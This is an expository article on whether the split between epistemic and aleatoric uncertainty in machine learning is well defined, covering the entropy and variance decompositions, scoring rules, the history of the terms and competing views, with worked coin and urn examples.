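# Whether the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is well defined

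## The two kinds of uncertainty and the formulas used to separate them

Machine-learning researchers often divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two kinds. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the part they attribute to chance or noise in the outcome, given what the model can observe. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the part they attribute to the model's lack of knowledge. The distinction is older than machine learning. People use it to decide which data to collect next, when a system should hand a case to a human, and how cautious an automated agent should be, but they disagree about whether it is well defined.

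A forecaster has two coins. The first is known to be fair. The second came from a trick shop that sells equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and nobody has looked at it. A sensible forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss of either coin. One look at the trick coin would reveal the result of every toss, but no amount of looking at the fair coin would help predict its tosses.

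If the forecaster has to bet on a single toss right now, the difference is irrelevant. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a widely cited survey, note that Bayesians often use this argument to defend a purely probabilistic treatment that ignores the source of the uncertainty. They reply that an agent can often decline to act, wait, or find out more first. Turning over the trick coin raises the chance of winning the bet from one half to certainty, but turning over the fair coin doesn't change it.

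Repetition matters too. Suppose an agent commits in advance to a hundred bets on heads. With the fair coin it wins about fifty of them, give or take five or so. With the trick coin it wins all hundred or loses all hundred. A safety-minded designer has reason to worry more about the second pattern, because an agent with a false belief about how a road or a patient behaves can repeat the same error every time it relies on that belief. (Hence the uncertainty penalty, which raises an agent's predicted cost wherever its estimated epistemic uncertainty is high.)

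### Parameters, posteriors and ensembles

The formulas use a few terms from Bayesian statistics. A model's *parameters*, written together as $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights of a neural network. For a coin, the only parameter is its probability of heads. Given $\theta$ and an input $x$, the model assigns a probability to each possible outcome $y$. These probabilities are its *predictive distribution*, $p(y \mid x, \theta)$.

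Training data $D$ rarely single out one value of $\theta$. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the parameters, reweights each setting by how well it accounts for the data, and arrives at the *posterior* distribution $p(\theta \mid D)$. To make one forecast, the Bayesian then averages the predictions of all the settings, each with its posterior weight:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

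The posterior for the fair coin has all its weight on $\theta = 1/2$, while the posterior for the trick coin has half its weight on $\theta = 0$ and half on $\theta = 1$. Both average to 1/2, so the average doesn't distinguish the two coins. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, which also averages to 1/2.

We can keep the difference only by looking at the predictions before averaging them. Each value of $\theta$ gives a predictive distribution, so the posterior over $\theta$ gives a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over predictive distributions. It represents uncertainty about the predicted probabilities themselves. A single trained network does not provide a second-order distribution. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, classify the uncertainty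 such a learner expresses as purely aleatoric, because it uses one hypothesis and represents no uncertainty about that hypothesis.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large neural network, so practitioners use substitutes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys them. Bayesian neural networks, which date back to MacKay (1992) and Neal (1995), approximate the posterior over the weights by fitting a simpler distribution to it or by drawing samples from it. An *ensemble* is a cruder substitute. The practitioner trains several networks for the same task, usually changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and treats their predictions as if they were draws from a second-order distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the deep-network version in 2017, and Gillis and Trappenberg still rate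 it the gold standard among the methods they cover. Practitioners hope the networks will agree on inputs where the data constrain their predictions and disagree elsewhere. *Ensemble spread* means any measure of that disagreement on one input.

### The entropy decomposition

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a distribution $q$ over a finite set of outcomes it is

$$H(q) = -\sum_y q(y) \ln q(y)$$

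and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A certain outcome has zero entropy. A fair coin has $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats (one bit), the maximum for two outcomes.

Write $q_\theta$ for the prediction at one parameter setting and $\bar q$ for the average prediction. The total uncertainty is $H(\bar q)$. Since $\bar q$ is the average of the $q_\theta$, the first factor in the sum can go back inside an expectation over the posterior:

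$$H(\bar q) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[-\sum_y q_\theta(y) \ln \bar q(y)\Big]$$

Now replace $\ln \bar q(y)$ with $\ln q_\theta(y) - \ln \frac{q_\theta(y)}{\bar q(y)}$, which changes nothing, and separate the two pieces:

$$H(\bar q) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(q_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_y q_\theta(y) \ln \frac{q_\theta(y)}{\bar q(y)}\Big]$$

The first term, the expected entropy, is how unpredictable the outcome would still be if we knew the right parameters, averaged over the candidates. Researchers read it as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, which they read as epistemic uncertainty. The sum inside it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the mutual information is zero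 exactly when all the candidates make the same prediction.

Because mutual information is symmetric, it also equals the average amount by which observing the outcome would reduce the entropy of the parameters. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) use this to choose training data, treating the input with the largest mutual information as the most informative one to label next.

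For the fair coin there is only one candidate, so $q_\theta$ and $\bar q$ coincide. The expected entropy is 0.693 nats and the mutual information is zero. For the trick coin, each candidate predicts its outcome with certainty, so the expected entropy is zero. Each candidate gives probability 1 to an outcome that has probability 1/2 under the average, so the divergence is $\ln 2$ and all 0.693 nats are mutual information. The mutual information is also the amount by which one toss reduces the forecaster's uncertainty about which coin it is, here from 0.693 nats to zero.

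The coin of unknown bias falls in between. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) calculate its mutual information as $\ln 2 - \tfrac12$, about 0.193 nats, which leaves 0.5 nats of expected entropy. If the first toss lands heads, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss rises to 2/3, the mutual information falls to about 0.137 nats, and the expected entropy stays at 0.5. With more tosses, the mutual information approaches zero and the expected entropy approaches the entropy of a toss with the coin's actual bias.

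### The variance decomposition

When the outcome is a number, such as a temperature or a braking distance, variance is often the handier measure. Let $m_\theta$ and $v_\theta$ be the mean and the variance of the outcome under one parameter setting. The average of $y^2$ under that setting is $v_\theta + m_\theta^2$. Average this over the posterior, subtract the square of the overall mean, and the total variance comes out as

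$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[v_\theta] + \big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[m_\theta^2] - \mathbb{E}_\theta[m_\theta]^2\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[v_\theta] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(m_\theta)$$

This is the law of total variance. The first term, the average variance within models, is labeled aleatoric, and the second, the variance between models, is labeled epistemic.

If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, each coin has a total variance of 0.25. For the fair coin, all of this variance is within the single model. For the trick coin, the variance within each model is zero, and the full 0.25 comes from the difference between the two models' means, 0 and 1.

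The same formulas apply to an ensemble, with a plain average over its members replacing the average over the posterior. Suppose three networks predict rain with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The table shows how their uncertainty splits, alongside the splits for the coins, with entropies in nats.

| Case | Forecast | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Total variance | Within models | Between models |
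|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Trick coin | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Coin of unknown bias | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Three-network ensemble | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.536 | 0.137 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The two decompositions agree exactly on the first two coins but only roughly on the other cases. For the coin with unknown bias, a third of the variance counts as epistemic, compared with 28% of the entropy.

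### Proper scoring rules

Entropy and variance are chosen from the possible measures of spread because of how people score forecasts. A *proper scoring rule* is a loss that a forecaster minimises in expectation by reporting its true probabilities. The rule is *strictly* proper if no other report does equally well.

The standard example is log loss, $-\ln q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.611, while reporting 90% gives 0.765 and reporting 50% gives 0.693. Honest reporting does not minimize every reasonable-looking loss. If the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), the same forecaster has an expected loss of 0.42 when reporting 70% but only 0.30 when reporting 100%.

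Under log loss, a forecaster that reports its actual beliefs has an expected loss equal to the entropy of those beliefs. Under squared error, the best single guess is the mean, and the expected loss is the variance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) builds on this older result from decision theory, in which the loss that matters for a decision determines a measure of uncertainty. People making different decisions may therefore rightly use different measures.

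A forecaster who doesn't know the parameters expects a log loss of $H(\bar q)$. Learning the parameters would reduce the expected loss to the expected entropy. The mutual information term is the size of that reduction, which for the trick coin is the entire expected loss. Alamri and colleagues show that every strictly proper loss on a full distribution gives its own version of this split into average entropy and disagreement.

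However, a forecaster who says 50% will score 0.693 on the next toss of either coin, whether it lands heads or tails. The rule rewards an honest forecast, but on that toss it gives the same score whether the forecast is based on knowledge or ignorance.

### Where the terms come from

*Aleatoric* comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and *epistemic* from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, according to *It's all in your head* (2026), an essay on probability in fine-tuning arguments. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces the pair to Ian Hacking's 1975 history of probability. Hacking used the words for two ideas of probability that were current between the time of Pascal and that of Laplace: the stable frequency of an event, and a degree of belief.

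Some philosophers deny that the first idea needs separate treatment. *It's all in your head* follows the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that a probability always expresses somebody's rational belief, even when chance causes the uncertainty. De Finetti's representation theorem connects the two ideas. If a person's beliefs about an infinite sequence of coin tosses don't depend on the order of the results, those beliefs can be written as a weighted mixture of coins with fixed biases. That mixture is in effect a second-order distribution, and the theorem doesn't assume that chances exist.

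Engineers then applied the words to uncertainty instead of probability. Hora in 1996, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in 2009, divided the total uncertainty in modelling and risk into an aleatory part and an epistemic part, though Hora warned that a clean separation is often impossible. Physicists distinguish statistical from systematic error, and Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, caution against equating this with the aleatoric–epistemic distinction. For example, an error bar that shrinks with more measurements is statistical, but it is also epistemic because it reflects ignorance of a parameter.

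In machine learning, Senge and colleagues used the distinction for medical decisions in 2014. The formulas developed separately. In 1956, Lindley proposed choosing experiments by their expected information gain, and in 2011 Houlsby and colleagues used the same quantity to choose training data. Yarin Gal stated in his 2016 thesis that total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and in 2017 Gal and colleagues applied those labels to the information-theoretic terms. That same year, Alex Kendall and Gal brought the distinction to computer vision in the paper that did most to spread it. Depeweg and colleagues derived both the entropy and the variance versions of the split for Bayesian neural networks, and used them to let an expert trade off noise against model error when training an agent. An earlier version of that work, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks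 with Latent Variables* (2017), already presented safe reinforcement learning as the aim.

The meaning of "knowledge" narrowed over time. According to Gruber and colleagues, Hora's sense of the word included expert judgement, extra variables and the right class of model, as well as data. Deep-learning researchers tended to assume that their networks were flexible enough to represent the true relationship, so they only needed to find the right parameters, which they could do with more training data.

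### Two commitments and three views

Current practice thus makes two commitments, which Young (2026) separates explicitly in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The first is to measure epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information term. The second is to define it as the uncertainty that more data removes, or in Kendall and Gal's words, "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Depeweg and colleagues adopt both within a page.

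Young argues that the two commitments can contradict each other, though they are easy to mistake for one. A forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect new data to raise or lower its expected entropy, because the average over everything it might see next equals the current value. Any fall it expects in total entropy must therefore come from the mutual information term. In the trick coin example, a single toss removes all 0.693 nats of mutual information. But the Bayesian result doesn't guarantee that the data an agent can actually collect will bear on the parameters it is ignorant of.

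Researchers have drawn three conclusions from these difficulties. Sale and colleagues argued in 2026 that the split is sound once the modelling setup is stated, and that its alleged failures are failures of particular mathematical frameworks. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, keep the distinction but doubt that expected entropy and mutual information measure it properly. Sale and Hüllermeier co-wrote both papers, so the two positions are compatible. Bickford Smith and colleagues hold that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers have assigned to them, and *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post by Kirchhof and colleagues, likewise finds that popular definitions contradict each other. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) describes fair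 agreement on the aleatoric term in the entropy framework, with epistemic uncertainty often left as "everything else". Researchers still disagree about what "reducible" means and which changes to the data or model count as reducing uncertainty. They also disagree about whether a model can be trained to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty, and whether disagreement within an ensemble measures that uncertainty or only random variation in training. Experiments provide evidence on whether the two estimates vary separately in practice or rise and fall together, which affects what an agent penalised for epistemic uncertainty will avoid.

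## The view that the split is sound once the modelling setup is stated

Structural engineers had this argument before machine-learning researchers did. An engineer who checks whether a building will survive a storm doesn't know how strong the worst wind will be, how strong the concrete is, or how accurately the equations predict the stress the wind will cause. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, gave a practical rule for sorting such uncertainties. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' term for aleatoric) otherwise.

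Whether an uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic therefore depends on the analysis. One engineer might treat the strongest wind of each year as a random draw and call the uncertainty about it aleatoric. Another, with a model of how storms form, might attribute part of the same uncertainty to gaps in that model and call that part epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen would accept both labels, because they hold that the words are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

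Engineers still take this advice. Li and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reliability Analysis* when they urge analysts to be clear about their assumptions. They add that the two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. They treat the wind on a building as random, but engineers estimate its distribution from past records, so the estimate is itself uncertain and improves as the records grow.

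### What the setup contains

According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, an analyst in machine learning has to fix the possible inputs, the possible outcomes, the class of models the learner may choose from, and the joint probability distribution that generates inputs and outcomes. The training data can then grow while the setup stays the same.

Proponents of this view compare three predictions within a stated setup: the best one possible from the input when the true distribution is known, the best one available within the chosen class of models, and the one the learner makes after fitting its data. Suppose the outcome is a car's braking distance at a certain speed, with a true mean of 30 metres and a variance of 4. The best straight line predicts 32 metres, and the learner's fitted line predicts 33. The fitted line's expected squared error is the variance plus the square of its distance from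 the true mean, so 4 + 9 = 13. Unlimited data would bring the prediction to 32 and the error to 8. Bringing the error down to 4 would also require a richer class of models, one that includes the right curve.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the gap between the curve and the best line *model uncertainty*, and the gap between the best line and the fitted one *approximation uncertainty*. They count both as epistemic. The remaining 4 is aleatoric and does not depend on the class of models. Gruber and colleagues turn this into a definition, in which aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of the outcome given the input and epistemic uncertainty is everything else. The two categories therefore cover all cases.

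Other definitions are looser. Haußmann and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that more data or better optimisation cannot decrease, "given the model class". Someone who applied only the test of whether more data helps would call the whole 8 aleatoric, including the part due to using a straight line. (Haußmann and colleagues avoid this, because they also count whatever improved modelling can reduce as epistemic.)

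Alamri and colleagues demonstrated the mistake in an experiment. They created a classification problem with a curved boundary and known true probabilities, then trained neural networks of various widths on 20,000 examples. Networks with only one or two units in each hidden layer made predictions that were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. The excess looked like noise because more data would not have removed it. But wider networks did remove it, so it was epistemic by Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definitions.

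Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier answer recent critics in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026) by appealing to the split's dependence on the setup. As Alamri and colleagues summarise the argument, what counts as reducible depends on what the setup allows to change, such as the amount of data, the features or the class of models. The same uncertainty can therefore be epistemic in one setup and aleatoric in another without contradiction. On this view, critics such as Bickford Smith and colleagues have found fault with particular formulas or unstated assumptions. A defender can answer Kirchhof and colleagues in the same way, since definitions written for different setups should differ.

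This reply settles some disputes. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how far away Paris is, and the chatbot can't tell whether the user means Paris in France or in Texas. If it gives each reading a probability of one half, its uncertainty about the answer is 0.693 nats. Hou and colleagues (2024) measured how far clarifications reduce this kind of entropy and labelled the reduction aleatoric, because the ambiguity comes from the data. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, object that Hou and colleagues also suggest asking the user for clarification, which removes uncertainty they had called irreducible. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce, and they count a clarifying question as an experiment. Under their definition, all 0.693 nats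 are epistemic if the chatbot may ask and aleatoric if it has to answer at once.

Alamri and colleagues would therefore replace the question "Is this uncertainty reducible?" with "Which resource would reduce it?" Young proves that an uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a way of acquiring data.

### An added feature and a hidden rule

To illustrate a change of setup, Hüllermeier and Waegeman plot two classes of points that overlap in the middle of a single feature's range. A learner that sees only this feature can't tell which class a new point in the overlap belongs to, however much data it has. When they add a second feature, the classes separate, and the aleatoric uncertainty in the overlap disappears.

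Adding the second feature also spreads the same data over a larger space. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the resulting rise in epistemic uncertainty to "more empty spaces". For example, if we divide the first feature into ten intervals, each with equal numbers of both classes, a hundred training points give about ten per interval. Dividing the second feature into ten as well makes a hundred squares, and if the points fall at random, about 37 of them stay empty. If each square contains only one class, aleatoric uncertainty drops from 0.693 nats to zero, because the two features together determine the class.

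We can quantify the epistemic part with a learner that treats every interval or square as a separate coin of unknown bias. In an interval with five observed points of each class, the mutual information is about 0.04 nats. In an empty square it is 0.193 nats, the same as for a coin that nobody has tossed, and the average over all the squares is about 0.15 nats. The learner's expected entropy in an empty square is still 0.5 nats, although the noise has gone and the true value is zero. The definition concerns the true distribution of outcomes, which the learner can only estimate.

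How much the epistemic part rises depends on the class of models. A learner restricted to straight boundaries would need far fewer points than one that has to learn each square separately. An irrelevant feature adds empty space but doesn't change the aleatoric uncertainty. A useful feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty on average, but can raise it for some cases. Suppose a drug works for 90% of patients, and a genetic test divides them into 80% for whom it always works and 20% for whom it works half the time. The average entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.139 nats, but for patients in the smaller group it rises to 0.693.

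Hüllermeier's lecture slides *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (2022) give a puzzle in which somebody spots a pattern while the inputs stay the same. The task is to predict the next number in a sequence that begins 116, 304, 194, 341, 224, 654 and continues for thirty more terms, ending at 156. Each number after the first is the remainder when 237 times the previous number is divided by 971, though the sequence looks random. For example, 116 × 237 is 27,492, which leaves a remainder of 304. The number after 156 is 74.

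Whether this uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what information the forecaster may use. The sequence visits every number from 1 to 970 once before it repeats. A forecaster who may use only the overall frequency of each number can do no better than a uniform guess, which has an entropy of 6.88 nats, all of it aleatoric. If the forecaster may also use the previous number, the aleatoric part is zero, because each number always has the same successor. Any remaining uncertainty is epistemic, and the amount of data needed to remove it depends on the class of models. A forecaster who keeps a table of which number follows which has to watch almost a full cycle, while one who knows that each number is the previous one times a fixed multiplier, modulo 971, can work out the multiplier from a single pair of neighbours.

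The puzzle also shows that the defenders disagree. An analyst who sees the previous number but hasn't spotted the rule linking it to the next one sees no way to reduce the uncertainty. That analyst is right to call the uncertainty aleatory under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's criterion, but wrong under Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definitions, because the previous number determines the next one even if nobody has noticed.

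### Does "irreducible" describe the world?

One objection is that if analysts choose the boundary, "irreducible" describes only their choices. In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, a review of how analysts' starting assumptions limit their conclusions, Fauriat (2026) calls the distinction a decision about where to stop refining, "not a property of the world".

Defenders of the split accept that it depends on the modelling setup. Gruber and colleagues point out that someone who had measured a die's starting position and every rotation could predict the roll, even though a die roll is the textbook case of chance. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated only relative to a model and its data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise say that the two kinds are not absolute, and that the distinction blurs if the learner may change the setup as it goes.

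But once the analyst has chosen the inputs and outcomes, the variance of the outcome given the input doesn't depend on the analyst. Claims about it can be tested, because no predictor that uses only those inputs can do better on average than the aleatoric part allows. If Hüllermeier's sequence were pure noise even given the previous number, nobody could get the average loss below 6.88 nats from that input. Someone who finds the rule gets the loss to zero and refutes the claim that the sequence is noise. So calling uncertainty "irreducible" is a claim about the world, though only relative to a choice of inputs, much as speed is relative to a choice of reference frame.

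This defence works for Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definitions but much less well for Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's rule, under which the label depends on what the modeller can foresee. A label assigned by that rule may still be enough for an engineer deciding where to spend a research budget.

A better prediction can show that some supposed noise was ignorance, but failing to find one never shows that the noise is real. No finite list of numbers can settle whether the process behind it is random or only very complicated, and Hüllermeier presents the number puzzle as a case of this uncertainty about the aleatoric uncertainty itself.

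Gruber and colleagues list omitted variables, measurement errors, wrong labels, missing records and changes in the world after training, and argue that such sources of uncertainty don't always divide into epistemic and aleatoric. Suppose an outcome equals twice the temperature plus noise with a variance of 1. The model sees only a thermometer reading, which leaves the true temperature with a variance of 2.25. The variance of the outcome given the reading is then 1 + 4 × 2.25 = 10. It is unclear whether the extra 9 is chance or ignorance, because no number of further readings from the same thermometer would remove it, but a better thermometer would.

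A defender can answer that the analyst must state whether the input is the reading or the true temperature. If it is the reading, all 10 are aleatoric. If it is the true temperature, 1 is aleatoric and 9 are epistemic. This answer is consistent, but it requires precision, and Gruber and colleagues find that published work often leaves both the definition and the causes of uncertainty unclear. The choice of input also matters for the common assumption that deep networks are flexible enough, which lets Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat the networks' model uncertainty as essentially zero. Gruber and colleagues reply that this assumes all the relevant features are available and measured without error. If a network is given only the readings, the variance is still 10, whatever the network's size.

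Some defenders of the split also criticize the estimates. *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, which Waegeman wrote with Jiménez and Jürgens, argues that current methods miss the part of epistemic uncertainty due to a model's bias.

The largest concession is that the setup may be wrong. Fauriat treats this as a third kind of uncertainty, about whether the variables, categories and class of models suit the problem. He illustrates it with an old example about a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning until the day before a holiday. Suppose the turkey starts out thinking every chance of being fed is equally likely. After 300 feedings, its total uncertainty about the next morning is about 0.022 nats, of which 0.0014 are epistemic. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are therefore both close to zero on the morning when the turkey is in most danger.

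Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this limit. They write that one can estimate a coin's bias from its tosses, but not if somebody may swap the coin between tosses. They doubt that one can practically quantify uncertainty over all the model classes one might have used, and they note that people normally draw inferences assuming their model is valid. That seems a fair reply to someone who wants a learner without assumptions, but it doesn't justify reading a low epistemic estimate as evidence that the assumptions are sound.

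### If all probability is belief

A more philosophical objection denies that aleatoric uncertainty exists. De Finetti, who took every probability to express a belief, wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". The statistician Dennis Lindley also treated uncertainty as personal. If they are right, all uncertainty seems to reflect somebody's lack of information rather than chance.

*It's all in your head* tests the idea on a computer program that prints either 0 or 1. The program may be calculating the 10,000th binary digit of pi or drawing on a source of random noise. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit will give each result a probability of one half in both cases. But when run repeatedly, the pi program prints the same digit every time, and the noisy one doesn't. A person can therefore have different beliefs about the two programs without believing in objective chance, provided that the beliefs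 cover more than one run.

De Finetti's representation theorem, which turns such beliefs into a mixture of coins, makes this exact. It applies when the person thinks the order of the runs irrelevant (de Finetti called such runs *exchangeable*) and the series could go on forever. The person's probability for any particular sequence of $n$ results with $k$ ones is then

$$P = \int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\mu(\theta)$$

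Here $\mu$ gives the weight of each bias $\theta$ in the mixture. $\theta$ can stand for the long-run fraction of ones, so there needn't be any coin.

An urn shows how this can happen. It starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The probability of red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For red, black, red it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12, and black, red, red gives the same. A coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 also gives 1/12 for each of these orders. The urn and the coin give equal probabilities for every sequence, although nothing in the urn has a fixed bias.

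The urn therefore has the same split as the coin of unknown bias, and we can now state it without mentioning chance. If a person learned the long-run fraction of red balls, the entropy of the next draw would fall by 0.193 nats on average, and 0.5 nats would remain. Aleatoric uncertainty is then the uncertainty a person expects to have left after learning the long-run frequency. Someone who knows that frequency and nothing else about the next draw has to use it as the probability of red. The pi program has the same split as the trick coin, with half the belief on "always 0" and half on "always 1", so all its uncertainty is epistemic. For a noise source known to be fair, all the belief is on a frequency of 1/2, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric.

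This defence still depends on a personal judgement about whether the order of the results matters, and people can reasonably differ about that. Someone who has worked out Hüllermeier's rule will not treat that sequence as exchangeable, while someone who hasn't may. A person who can measure how fast a coin spins may treat only tosses with the same spin as alike. Choosing a setup therefore still involves choosing which cases to treat as alike. The theorem also applies only to a series that could go on forever. If we draw the two balls from the urn without putting any back, the orders red–black and black–red are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but the colours always differ. No mixture of coins behaves like that, because a coin of any bias gives the same result on two tosses at least half the time.

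Few practitioners will need to decide whether chance exists. Gruber and colleagues observe that, for most real datasets, determinists and their opponents agree that nobody can predict the outcome from the recorded inputs without error, and that it is useful to treat the relationship as random.

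## The view that the split is sound but entropy measures it badly

Wimmer and colleagues accept the algebra of the entropy decomposition but doubt that its two terms are good measures of noise and ignorance. By 2023, machine-learning researchers had adopted both measures with hardly any criticism.

They listed the properties a good measure should have and then checked the formulas against the list. For an outcome with two possibilities, such as a coin toss, the measures apply to a forecaster's belief about one number, the probability of heads. The forecaster may be certain that this probability is 0.5, think 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely, or spread its belief over the whole range from 0 to 1.

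### The six axioms

Wimmer and colleagues call their requirements axioms. The table lists them in plain words, with the results for entropy and variance. A3 and A4 each have a weak version, in which uncertainty must not fall, and a strict version, in which it must rise. The table uses the strict versions.

| Axiom | Requirement | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | No uncertainty is negative | Meets it | Meets it |
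| A1 | Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the forecaster is certain of the probability | Meets it | Meets it |
| A2 | Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when every probability is equally likely | Epistemic part fails | Epistemic part fails |
| A3 | Spreading a belief out around the same mean raises epistemic and total uncertainty | Total stays the same | Total stays the same |
| A4 | Sliding a belief towards 50/50 raises aleatoric and total uncertainty | Aleatoric part can fall | Meets it |
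| A5 | Sliding a belief in any direction leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | Fails | Meets it |

Total entropy fails the strict version of A3 because it depends only on the average forecast, which is the same for the fair coin and the trick coin. Wimmer and colleagues think a measure of total uncertainty should give the two coins different values.

They also wrongly state that mutual information breaks A3. Mutual information is the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the candidates. Spreading the candidates out around the same mean does not change the first term. It lowers the second, by Jensen's inequality, because the entropy curve is dome-shaped. Mutual information therefore rises, as A3 requires. It is zero for a belief fixed on 0.5, 0.020 nats for candidates at 0.4 and 0.6, 0.082 for 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.693 for 0 and 1.

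The example in the paper doesn't support the claim either. It moves from a belief split equally between probabilities of 0.45 and 0.95 to a uniform belief over all probabilities. The mean drops from 0.70 to 0.50, so A3 doesn't apply, and mutual information rises anyway, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023), which Wimmer co-authored, corrected the error within months, but *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) repeats it as one reason for preferring variance to entropy.

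Sale and colleagues made a smaller error. They state in a theorem that variance satisfies the strict version of A3, but their proof covers only the epistemic part. Total variance for a yes-or-no outcome is the mean forecast times one minus the mean forecast, so spreading a belief around its mean doesn't change the total.

Wimmer and colleagues report no violation of A4, but expected entropy can violate it when the belief is lopsided. Suppose a forecaster puts two-thirds of its belief on a 20% chance of heads and one-third on a 95% chance, for a mean of 45%. If both chances rise by five percentage points, to 25% and 100%, the mean reaches 50% and A4 requires aleatoric uncertainty to rise. The expected entropy instead falls from 0.400 to 0.375 nats, because a 100% chance has zero entropy. The average variance within models does rise, from 0.1225 to 0.125.

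### Complete ignorance and the trick coin

The most serious objection is that entropy attributes most of an ignorant forecaster's uncertainty to noise. Statisticians often represent ignorance of a coin's bias by a uniform belief over all biases, which they justify by Laplace's principle of indifference. If that is right, epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum before the first toss. But mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is only 0.193 nats, while expected entropy, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, is 0.5 nats, or 72% of the total.

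The problem looks worse with the trick coin, where the forecaster has ruled out every bias except 0 and 1 but mutual information is still at its maximum of 0.693 nats. Wimmer and colleagues grant that the numbers are correct and meaningful, but conclude that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

Switching to variance doesn't help, because it ranks the two coins in the same order (0.25 against 0.083). Sale and colleagues acknowledge that their measures fail A2 and say the axiom is hard to satisfy and controversial.

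No measure can satisfy both A2 and the strict version of A3. The uniform belief becomes the belief about the trick coin if the weight on every candidate is moved to the ends of the range without changing its average. For a candidate at 0.7, 70% of the weight moves to 1 and 30% moves to 0. The belief about the trick coin is therefore a spread-out version of the uniform belief with the same mean, so strict A3 requires it to have more epistemic uncertainty. But under A2, no belief can have more than the uniform belief. A measure can satisfy both A2 and the weak version of A3, but only by giving the two coins the same value.

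Every measure that responds to spread as A3 strictly demands also fails A2, so that failure can't count as a defect peculiar to entropy. The choice of which coin involves more ignorance depends on what the measure is for. If it is meant to help someone decide whether to pay for a trial toss before betting, the trick coin should score higher, because the toss reveals everything about it. If it is meant to reflect how many possibilities remain open, the coin of unknown bias should score higher.

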